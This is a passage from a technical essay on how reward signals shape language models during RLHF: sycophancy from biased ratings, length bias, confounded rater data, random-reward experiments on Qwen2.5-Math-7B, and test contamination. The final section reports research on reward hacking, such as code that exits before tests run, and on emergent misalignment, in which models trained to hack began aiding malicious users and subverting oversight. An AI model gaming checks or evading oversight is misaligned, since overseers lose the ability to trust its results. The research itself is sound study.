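The covariance of two quantities, Cov, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together. The formula is exact, but it becomes simpler when the anchor is strong. If r/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The constant 1 contributes nothing to the covariance and the denominator is close to 1, so

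change in agreement ≈ Cov(A, r) / β

So as a developer begins to relax the anchor, agreement rises if the base model's agreeing responses get more reward on average than its correcting ones, and falls if they get less. Since A is either 0 or 1, its covariance with reward equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the base model's agreement rate and the gap is the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. This is the same growth rate as for goblins, evaluated at the start of training.

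For example, if the base model agrees 40% of the time, the reward gap is 0.1 and β is 0.2, the change is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.12, so agreement rises to about 52%. The exact formula gives 52.4% if every agreeing response scores 0.1 more than every correcting one. With the same reward gap and β, a base model that agreed only 2% of the time would rise to just over 3%, because p(1 − p) is much smaller. The same flaw in a reward model therefore increases agreement most when the base model is about equally likely to agree or correct.

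The approximation is inaccurate when the anchor is weak. With β = 0.02, it predicts an agreement rate of 160%, while the exact answer is 99%. It can also get the direction of the change wrong. For example, if every correcting response scores 0.05 and agreeing responses score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 1, the mean gap is −0.04. With β = 1, agreement falls from 40% to 39%, but with β = 0.2 it rises to 56%, because the few agreeing responses that score 1 become much more likely. A developer who compared only average scores would not expect this rise.

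A behaviour's covariance with a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of its covariances with each reward, which makes OpenAI's account of GPT-4o easier to check. Suppose the primary signal scored agreeing answers 0.2 lower than correcting ones, and the thumbs signal scored them 0.4 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gap is −0.08. With equal weights it is +0.1, the gap in the worked example, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI could measure both signals' gaps by scoring stored answers, without training another model. Those gaps would show which way the combined reward pushed the model, at least while the anchor was strong, but only a training run would show how far the model moved.

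### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that raters prefer response y to response y′ at 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). The difference in reward, r(y) − r(y′), is therefore the log-odds that raters prefer y. If the formula can fit the raters' choices exactly, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If this preference is equally strong in every comparison, a gap of 0.1 means that raters choose the agreeing response 52.5% of the time. In the worked example, a preference this slight would be enough to raise the agreement rate from 40% to 52%.

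The reward gap depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward favours correction. The Bradley–Terry formula usually fits the choices imperfectly, and Shapira and colleagues can then guarantee that the reward favours agreement only when the raters' bias exceeds a margin that grows with the error.

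Raters may favour agreement because it feels more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also hold the same mistaken belief, in which case the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that data collected this way produces more sycophantic models. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are collected this way.

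### Experiments on agreement, and a penalty

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In the other, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This was slightly more common when the user challenged the model's answer.

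The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to test whether the gap predicted behaviour. This method draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, which optimises for reward without changing the model's weights. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. A model trained with RL was also more sycophantic than its SFT predecessor.

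The best-of-N result is less surprising because the same scores sorted the prompts into two groups and selected the responses. It was still a real test, since the researchers measured the gap on responses from a different model. Comparing the RL model with its predecessor shows only the total effect of one RL stage. Neither experiment changed the raters' comparisons, so only the mathematics supports the link from biased data to a biased reward.

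*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports an intervention on preference data that tested formatting instead of agreement. Adding examples that favoured particular formats noticeably biased the reward model, even though they made up less than 1% of the data. Best-of-N sampling, DPO and the RL algorithm PPO all then exploited the bias. Filtering the data did not remove enough of the bias, so developers can't rely on cleaning the comparisons afterwards.

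Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. For each prompt, the penalty is

max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over its correcting ones. Of all models that agree no more often than the base model did, the one trained with this penalty stays closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. In the worked example the penalty is 0.1 and agreement returns to 40%. In the example with rare high scores it is 0.13 at β = 0.2, even though the mean gap was negative.

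The penalty only stops RL from increasing sycophancy, so any already in the base model remains. It also requires a program that can detect whether a response endorses a belief, and a way to know that the belief is false. Responses often endorse beliefs through emphasis or omission, and RL would tend to find responses that the program misclassifies. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty without testing it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. For practical use, they suggest one penalty for all such prompts, since calculating a separate value for each would take a lot of compute and the values might not carry over to new prompts.

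### Rewriting an answer twice

We can't tell from a gap in scores which property of the responses earned the higher reward. One test is to have a language model rewrite a response so that only one attribute changes, then score both versions, but language models tend to tidy up the rest of the response too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. Write R(y) for the reward of response y, and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y in which the attribute is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). The estimated effect of the attribute on one response is

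R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not

Averaging over all responses gives the average effect of the attribute. Each comparison uses only the scores of two rewritten texts, so the rewriting model's habits should affect both scores alike.

One test estimated the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. An estimate from this single rewrite would make the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, so it was zero for this review. As the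 researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The errors cancel if the unintended changes are of the same kind in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on whether the attribute is present. Correcting typos meets both conditions fairly well. Agreement would be harder to study, because rewriting an answer to agree with the user may also make it warmer, while rewriting it to disagree may make it colder. When the user is wrong about a fact, an answer that agrees is also false, so no rewrite can change agreement without changing accuracy. Praise for a user's poem would be easier to study. The attribute also has to make sense for the text. When the researchers had a neutral question about folding clothes rewritten to sound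 positive and then negative, the final version mentioned clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models. Double rewriting gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than simply comparing responses that had an attribute with those that lacked it, and larger effects for sentiment. They concluded that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. One model, built to correct another's biases, including length bias, had improved less than the simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalise complexity.

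However, a reward model whose scores don't depend on length itself can still make answers longer if longer responses contain more useful facts, just as a reward for jokes could make mentions of goblins more common. To predict what RL will do, a developer should therefore compare the base model's long and short responses to the same prompt. Double rewriting is more useful for deciding how to correct the reward.

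### Length bias in data and in training

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, found that length had a large effect on a different reward model. They had GPT-4o-mini lengthen or shorten responses without changing their meaning, for example by adding or removing filler and repetition. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of these edits reversed the reward model's ranking of the two responses. By this measure, 47.4% of 49,861 pairs were biased.

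That percentage doesn't apply to preference data in general, because Kim and colleagues selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They also compared edited responses with unedited ones, so any tidying by the rewriting model could have affected the count. If tidying raised scores, it would have created some reversals when the shorter response was lengthened and prevented others when the longer one was shortened. The two studies can both be right about their own reward models. They also edited length differently, as some of Reber and colleagues' longer versions added information.

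Kim and colleagues then used their edited responses to retrain a reward model. Some of the new pairs had the same length but different content, so length could not explain which response was better. On comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model chose that answer 24.9% of the time and the retrained one 49.3%. Retraining removed the strong preference for length, but the new model did no better than chance on these pairs.

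The researchers also trained language models with each reward model, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The model trained with the corrected reward gave answers 45% shorter than the model trained with the original, and its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 was 37.2% instead of 19.0%. SFT had already increased average answer length by 49%, and RL with the original reward changed it by less than 1%. Anyone who compared only the final and pretrained models might therefore have blamed the reward for verbosity that came from SFT.

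### Who rates which answers

Apart from any effect of length or tone, the comparisons used to train a reward model can mislead it. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, give the example of people who use hate speech. These people are more likely than others to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so the reader's attitude is a confounder. If readers choose what to read, such posts will get higher ratings than the general public would give them.

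*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) examines how chatbot ratings can mislead a reward model when users rate answers to their own prompts. If experts ask technical questions and like short answers, while beginners ask simple questions and like long ones, the model may learn that technical questions deserve short answers. It would then serve beginners badly when they asked something technical. Recording who is an expert helps only if some beginners in the data also asked technical questions, a requirement statisticians call overlap, or positivity.

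Selection also affects which responses get rated. Frauen and colleagues note that some responses are more likely than others to reach raters, and that ratings may be missing for reasons connected with what they would have been. For example, mildly dissatisfied users may leave without rating, while delighted ones press the thumbs-up button. When the missing information can't be recovered, Frauen and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis, which works out how much a hidden confounder of a given strength could change the conclusion, and partial identification, which gives the range of values that the data allow instead of a single estimate.

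Assigning texts to readers at random removes this confounding, and many crowdsourced datasets were already collected this way. Lin and colleagues use such data to estimate how people would rate a new model's texts. They multiply each rating by the probability that the new model would write the text, divided by the probability that the study would show it. If the first probability is three times the second, the rating counts three times. The estimate again assumes overlap, meaning that the study could have shown any text the new model might write. A few texts with very large weights can also make the estimate unstable, so Lin and colleagues add a model that predicts ratings and use the weighted data to correct its errors. The combined estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that it remains unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the predicted ratings are right, and in a randomised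 study the researchers know the assignment probabilities.

An instrumental variable might help when nobody has randomised the texts. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes instruments to separate the effect of a response's quality on human preference from that of surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention an earlier attempt to use a pretrained reward model as the instrument. It is hard to find an instrument that affects the response and influences the rating only through it.

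A developer could estimate the effect of length on approval, for example, by telling the model to be brief on a random half of prompts. If the instruction shortens answers by 100 words and lowers approval by 4 percentage points, the instrumental-variable estimate is 4 points per 100 words. But a brief answer may also leave out useful facts. If the missing facts account for 3 of the 4 points, the true effect of length is 1 point per 100 words, and the developer cannot detect the error from the ratings alone.

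An instrument also removes only the influence of common causes. The diagram in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* places surface features on the path from the response to the reward model's score, which makes them mediators. An instrument for the whole response would leave that path in place, so the estimate would still include any reward for length. Separating quality from length would require an instrument that changes one without the other, or pairs of responses of equal length like those of Kim and colleagues.

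Even with ideal random assignment, raters would still like flattery. Their ratings would accurately measure their preference for agreeable answers, and the reward model would learn it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a separate problem in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that ratings often don't express what people really want. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent ratings leaned systematically in one direction, so averaging doesn't cancel them out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the labels depend on which raters are included, but not that the remaining ratings are more genuine.

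Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may also shift what raters prefer, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If many raters work under the same strain, averaging their ratings would not remove the shift. The hypothesis is still untested, though the paper includes a plan for testing it. There is also less public evidence of strain among people who compare chatbot answers than among those who label harmful content. Where the answers are randomly assigned, strain would be an effect modifier rather than a confounder, and the ratings would correctly describe the preferences of people under strain. Developers could test whether those preferences differ from other people's by randomly varying the raters' workload or the tasks they do beforehand.

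## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

A reward for flattery changes a model because flattering answers score higher than others, but a reward with no connection to the answers could also raise a model's test scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

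Other flawed rewards also raised scores. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer that contained a typeset box added 13.8. Random rewards given with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually led to similar gains, while a probability of zero changed nothing, because every answer then received the same reward.

The same random rewards had little effect on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, or lowered their scores. They also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on newer problems. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On AIME 2025, whose problems are more recent than the models' training data, rewards that were not based on the true answers changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

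### A placebo for training

A random reward can serve as a control in RL fine-tuning, like a placebo in a drug trial. The model trains on the same prompts, samples answers in the same way and undergoes the same number of updates by the same algorithm, but the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is correct.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that a reward set by a coin toss carries no information about whether an answer is correct, given the prompt and the training so far. Swapping the answer key for a different one would leave the distribution of possible training runs unchanged, because no training step uses the key. The proof also requires that nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop training or which run to keep. A researcher who trains several models on random rewards and reports the one with the best test score breaks this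 condition.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% before RL, 70.8% after RL with random rewards and 78.5% after RL with correct rewards. The 7.7-point difference between the two trained models estimates how much information about correctness added, given the rest of the training. Comparing only the correctly rewarded model with the model before RL would wrongly attribute the full 29.1-point gain to that information.

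Random and correct rewards seem to have improved the model in different ways, so it doesn't follow that about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards had nothing to do with correctness. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no means of running it. After 150 steps of training, the share rose to 82% with random rewards and fell to 47% with correct ones.

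Random rewards can also lower a model's scores, so they are not an inert control. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison with other models and a variant of GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 6.1 points on MATH-500 from correct rewards and lost 5.7 from random ones. The difference between the two results is 11.8 points, nearly twice what the model gained from correct rewards. This is the right estimate of the benefit of switching from random to correct rewards, but the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to train the model at all is 6.1.

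The starting score does not affect the difference between the gains from correct and random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, underestimated how well their models performed before training. Graphcore's note on *Spurious Rewards* gives the starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If that figure is right and the trained models' scores stand, random rewards added only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2, but the difference is still 7.7.

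### How clipping can strengthen existing habits

The formula for the ideal KL-anchored model predicts that random rewards change nothing, because every output has the same expected reward. The higher scores also can't be explained by the fact that many of the model's answers are already correct. As Shao and colleagues point out, if most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. The explanation must therefore involve how the algorithm makes its updates, or chance.

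Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, the cap on how much GRPO can gain from changing a token's probability in one update. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and A the advantage of the answer. The algorithm maximises

min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A}

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. A common choice is ε = 0.2. Once ρ exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the probability up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8, only the upward push remains. Random rewards produce positive and negative advantages equally often, so the pushes cancel within the range, and outside it the net push is back towards the old probability.

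This correction treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the token can receive the upward correction but never the downward one. A token with a probability of 0.05 has an upper limit of 0.06, which it can reach, so it can receive both. Over many updates, clipping should therefore favour tokens the model was already likely to write.

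Shao and colleagues tested this by turning clipping off, either directly or by making only one update per batch of answers, which keeps ρ at its starting value of 1. The gain of about 21 points then disappeared in the runs they compared. But results without clipping varied greatly between random seeds, and some of these runs also reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues did not settle on a mechanism in the first version of the paper, but in the revised abstract of February 2026 they present clipping bias as the explanation.

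Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion from repeated runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and similar settings. Their unclipped runs often improved, while clipped runs could get worse. If models can improve without clipping, clipping cannot be necessary for the gain. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs, because random changes largely cancel over hundreds of updates, whereas small changes in a constant direction accumulate.

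Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's outputs more predictable. Without it, the outputs became more varied. Accuracy could rise with or without clipping, but clipping also kept training stable. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 unclipped steps, then collapsed when the updates became too large.

### Code and answer formats

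Clipping may explain how random rewards strengthen a habit, but scores rise only if that habit helps the model answer correctly. Shao and colleagues proposed that the habit is writing code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%.

If these two accuracies had stayed the same, the extra code would have raised overall accuracy to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%. That is a gain of about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4 observed. Even this gain can be attributed to code only if code caused the higher accuracy, and the model may instead have used code on easier problems.

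Shao and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the answers. When they made every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. In another experiment, they withheld the reward from any answer that contained the word "python". Rewards for the answer format then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewards for wrong labels still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Training could therefore have strengthened other useful habits besides writing code, such as avoiding repetition.

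Part of the gain may have come from answer formats and prompts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template substantially lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from RL was a return to the accuracy it had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind the original finding, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did, without changing the weights. Lyu's rescoring of stored outputs also showed how much of a gain can depend on where a model writes its answer.

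These accounts are compatible with the clipping explanation, because format and code would mediate the effect of the updates on the score. A random reward doesn't favour boxed answers over others, so the increase in boxed answers still needs an explanation.

### Memorised test problems

A model might also have learned to recall the answers. To check, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem from its first 60%. So MATH-500 problems were almost certainly in Qwen's pretraining data, which is a form of test contamination.

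Clipping would fit well with this explanation because it favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and a memorised answer consists of such tokens. A model that has memorised the answers could still start with a low score if the prompt or format interferes with recall.

To see what happens without memorised answers, Wu, Zhang and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, in separate experiments on 5-step and 10-step expressions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of its 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Performance collapsed when the researchers rewarded only wrong answers.

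The result shows that random rewards don't help on every task, but it does not isolate contamination. Compared with the MATH-500 experiment, the researchers changed the training problems as well as the test. They also used a different correct reward, because the answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right. For an output a and a true answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

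where ε is now just a small number that prevents division by zero. An output of 100.5 when the answer is 100 earns about 0.75. The experiment reports this reward instead of the share of exact answers. Long decimal arithmetic may also be a task in which the model has fewer useful habits to strengthen. Random rewards could then fail for that reason, even if memorisation had nothing to do with the gain on MATH-500.

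### Interventions inside the trained model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the base model with a copy trained on spurious rewards, which can be random, format-only or deliberately wrong. They focused on problems the base model got wrong and the trained copy got right. Activation patching between the two models pointed to layers 18 to 20.

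The researchers then restored the base model's weights in those layers' MLP blocks, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge. Accuracy on the selected MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%. The base model scored 78% on them, so restoring the weights removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. When they restored layers 21 and 22 instead, accuracy fell by 6 points. On LiveMathBench, where memorisation is unlikely, accuracy stayed at 70% throughout.

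The base model's 78% is surprising, because the selection rule should have left only problems it failed. Many of those failures may reflect chance or answer format. A model's answers are also likely to be easily changed on problems where it goes from wrong to right, so almost any disturbance could make some of them wrong again. The lack of change on LiveMathBench is therefore better evidence for memorisation than the fall on the selected problems alone.

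Yan and colleagues also changed the activity of ten neurons at a time. At layer 18, weakening them lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. The researchers had chosen these neurons partly because they made the correct answer's tokens more likely, so some effect was to be expected. But neurons chosen in the same way had no consistent effect on the clean test, which again suggests that the model relies on something extra when it answers the contaminated tests.

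A final intervention weakened 50 neurons only when a detector classified the prompt as memorised. Of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, the detector flagged 79 and the model got 19 wrong again, so this intervention accounts for only a minority of the improvement. Scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench did not change because the detector flagged none of their problems. This shows that the detector is selective, but it does not show that the neurons are irrelevant to new problems.

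### Why contamination is not a confounder here

Contamination is a feature of the shared starting checkpoint, so it can't confound a comparison between rewards that researchers assign, though it is often called a confounder. The memorised problems had no influence on which copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the random rewards. Apart from variation between runs, the 7.7-point difference is a fair estimate of what correct rewards added to this model's score on this test.

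A comparison between Qwen and Llama is confounded because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also had more training in mathematics and tended to write code. Any of these differences could explain why random rewards helped it more.

Within one model, contamination is an effect modifier. It also makes the test a worse measure of reasoning, because a higher score may reflect better recall. The invented figures below show how both issues can arise in a test where half the problems are leaked and half are new.

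| Accuracy (%) | Leaked problems | New problems | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After random rewards | 90 | 52 | 71 |
| After correct rewards | 92 | 66 | 79 |
| Correct minus random | 2 | 14 | 8 |

The whole-test scores are close to the real ones for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On new problems, correct rewards add 14 points more than random ones, which add only 2 points to the untrained model's score. A reader who saw only the whole-test scores might conclude that correct rewards add little beyond what random ones do. The subtraction is correct in every column, but the whole-test figure is a poor measure of reasoning. Separate scores for old and new problems would fix this, but more training runs would not.

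### Gains on problems the model had not memorised

*Mirage or Method?* reports that random rewards sometimes raise scores even on uncontaminated tests, which should not happen if contamination were the whole explanation. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles from KOR-Bench. Neither model could complete any truncated problem from the "Operation" or "Puzzle" categories word for word, and the researchers classed both categories, along with "Cipher", as uncontaminated. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

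| Model and test | Before RL (%) | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | +30.2 | +16.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | +6.1 | −5.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, Cipher | 4.8 | +15.6 | −1.2 | 16.8 |
| Llama, Cipher | 8.4 | +3.2 | −4.0 | 7.2 |

On MATH-500, correct rewards helped Qwen far more than Llama, but the difference between correct and random rewards was similar for both models. Most of the gap between the models therefore came from how they responded to random rewards, which served as the placebo. On Operation, random rewards helped both models, with no sign of contamination.

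Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to model-task alignment, which is how well a model's existing abilities fit the task. They measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k was high for both models on Operation and low on Cipher. If they are right, random rewards help a model use an ability it already has, but it can learn something unfamiliar only from correct rewards.

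The Operation gains do not prove that random rewards improved reasoning. Rewarding only the answer format added 10.0 points for Qwen and 8.4 for Llama, so format could account for nearly all of Llama's 8.8-point gain. Completing truncated problems detects only verbatim memory, so this test can miss what a model may have learned from reworded versions. High pass@k is ambiguous because memorised answers raise it too.

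Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the model's current accuracy. Suppose n answers in a group of G are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, correct rewards give these answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards reduce this total by the same amount on average, so correct answers have no average advantage at any level of accuracy. Chen and colleagues call this loss "damage" and note that it shrinks as accuracy rises for a model that is usually right. The calculation helps to explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why they improve.

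They also report gains in the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which they take as evidence against contamination. However, they measured those gains on MATH-500, and they describe both the model's base and its teacher as contaminated on that test.

Mao and colleagues tested the effect of answer quality separately from the effect of the model being trained. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining, and had each generate a set of answers to arithmetic problems. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, using the same random rewards, and repeated the experiment 16 times.

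When both models received answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later model gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later model 13.7. Since both models received identical answers and rewards in each case, the difference between their gains must come from the models themselves. The problems were synthetic, so recall of a published test can't explain the difference, although midtraining may have included similar exercises.

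In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a midtraining checkpoint improved from 20.5% accuracy to as much as 68.5% on real problems. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, so it doesn't show what usually happens. Without the instruction, none of the 32 runs scored above 23%, so some information in the prompt mattered even though there was no problem to solve.

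Mao and colleagues explain these results by "reachability", the performance a checkpoint can reach with further training under fixed rules and a fixed budget. They propose measuring it with random-reward training. Researchers often test what a model knows by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations, but the probe may learn the task from the labels it receives. Random rewards supply no labels, so the average gain gives a lower limit on how much the model could improve without being told which answers are correct.

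Applying the method to OLMo 2 suggested three stages. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped with arithmetic. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards only 4.3. Shortly into midtraining, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, but four of the eight runs produced nearly all of that gain. This last stage is hardly stable. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

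Reachability alone does not explain the gains, because calling a performance reachable means only that training can produce it. The experiments with identical answers and random tokens add to the explanation by showing that the starting model and the prompt both matter. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned only a more reliable way to produce answers it could already find.

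### The experiment that would settle the dispute

*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination can't explain gains on synthetic arithmetic, and clipping can't be necessary if unclipped models also improve, but either may still explain much of the original result on MATH-500. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* says that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

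A crossed experiment would train each of several models separately with random and correct rewards, then test every trained model on old problems and on newly written problems of the same type and difficulty. *Mirage or Method?* comes closest, but its clean tests involve different skills from its contaminated ones, and it used different training data for mathematics and logic. A better version would use the same training data, prompts and scoring throughout. The second test would require no extra training, because each trained model can be tested on both sets of problems.

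Researchers could also assign the contamination themselves. They could continue pretraining two copies of one open checkpoint on datasets that are identical except that one includes a random half of the test problems with their solutions. They would then train each model using RL with random or correct rewards, with and without clipping, giving eight combinations in total.

If memorisation explains the gain, random rewards should help mainly on the leaked problems, and only in the model that saw them. If the fit between model and task is enough to produce the gain, they should also help on the unleaked half and in the uncontaminated model. Turning off clipping should remove the gain if clipping causes it. If random rewards mostly teach the answer format, the gain should shrink when the untrained model is given a suitable prompt and scored by a program that accepts answers in any format.

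The number of runs may be the main obstacle. In Mao and colleagues' best case, half of the eight runs gained around 50 points and the rest almost nothing, a standard deviation of about 30 points. If other models varied as much, the difference in average gain between two sets of eight random-reward runs would have a standard error of about 15 points. That is twice the 7.7-point difference that Shao and colleagues found between correct and random rewards.

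## Why learning to cheat on tests can make a model worse in other ways

Unlike a random reward, a reward from a flawed checker carries information about the model's answers, but some of that information reflects the flaw. For example, if a checker marks code as correct whenever the tests raise no error, code that exits before the tests start gets full marks. A model that learns this trick is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task.

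A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also start to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, Betley and co-workers used SFT to train models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic later reported the same effect after RL. Their models learned to hack coding tests, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to subvert oversight. Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable mostly prevented this wider misbehaviour, although the model still hacked the tests.

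Learning to hack tests may not be enough by itself to make a model misbehave in other ways. Let M(h, c) be the amount of broad misbehaviour after training in which the model hacks (h = 1) or doesn't (h = 0), in a context c such as a prompt that permits hacking. If hacking is enough by itself to cause broad misbehaviour, M(1, c) − M(0, c) should be positive in every context. If the context matters, M(1, c) should differ between contexts even when the model hacks equally often in all of them.

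In SFT, researchers can isolate the effect of a request's context by keeping the training answers identical and changing only the request. Betley and co-workers did this by having the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The models trained on these examples showed almost no emergent misalignment on the standard questions. In RL, the model writes its own training answers, so changing the prompt also changes the answers it learns from. RL experiments therefore isolate the effect of context less well, but they are closer to how developers accidentally produce reward hacking.

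### One hack in several contexts

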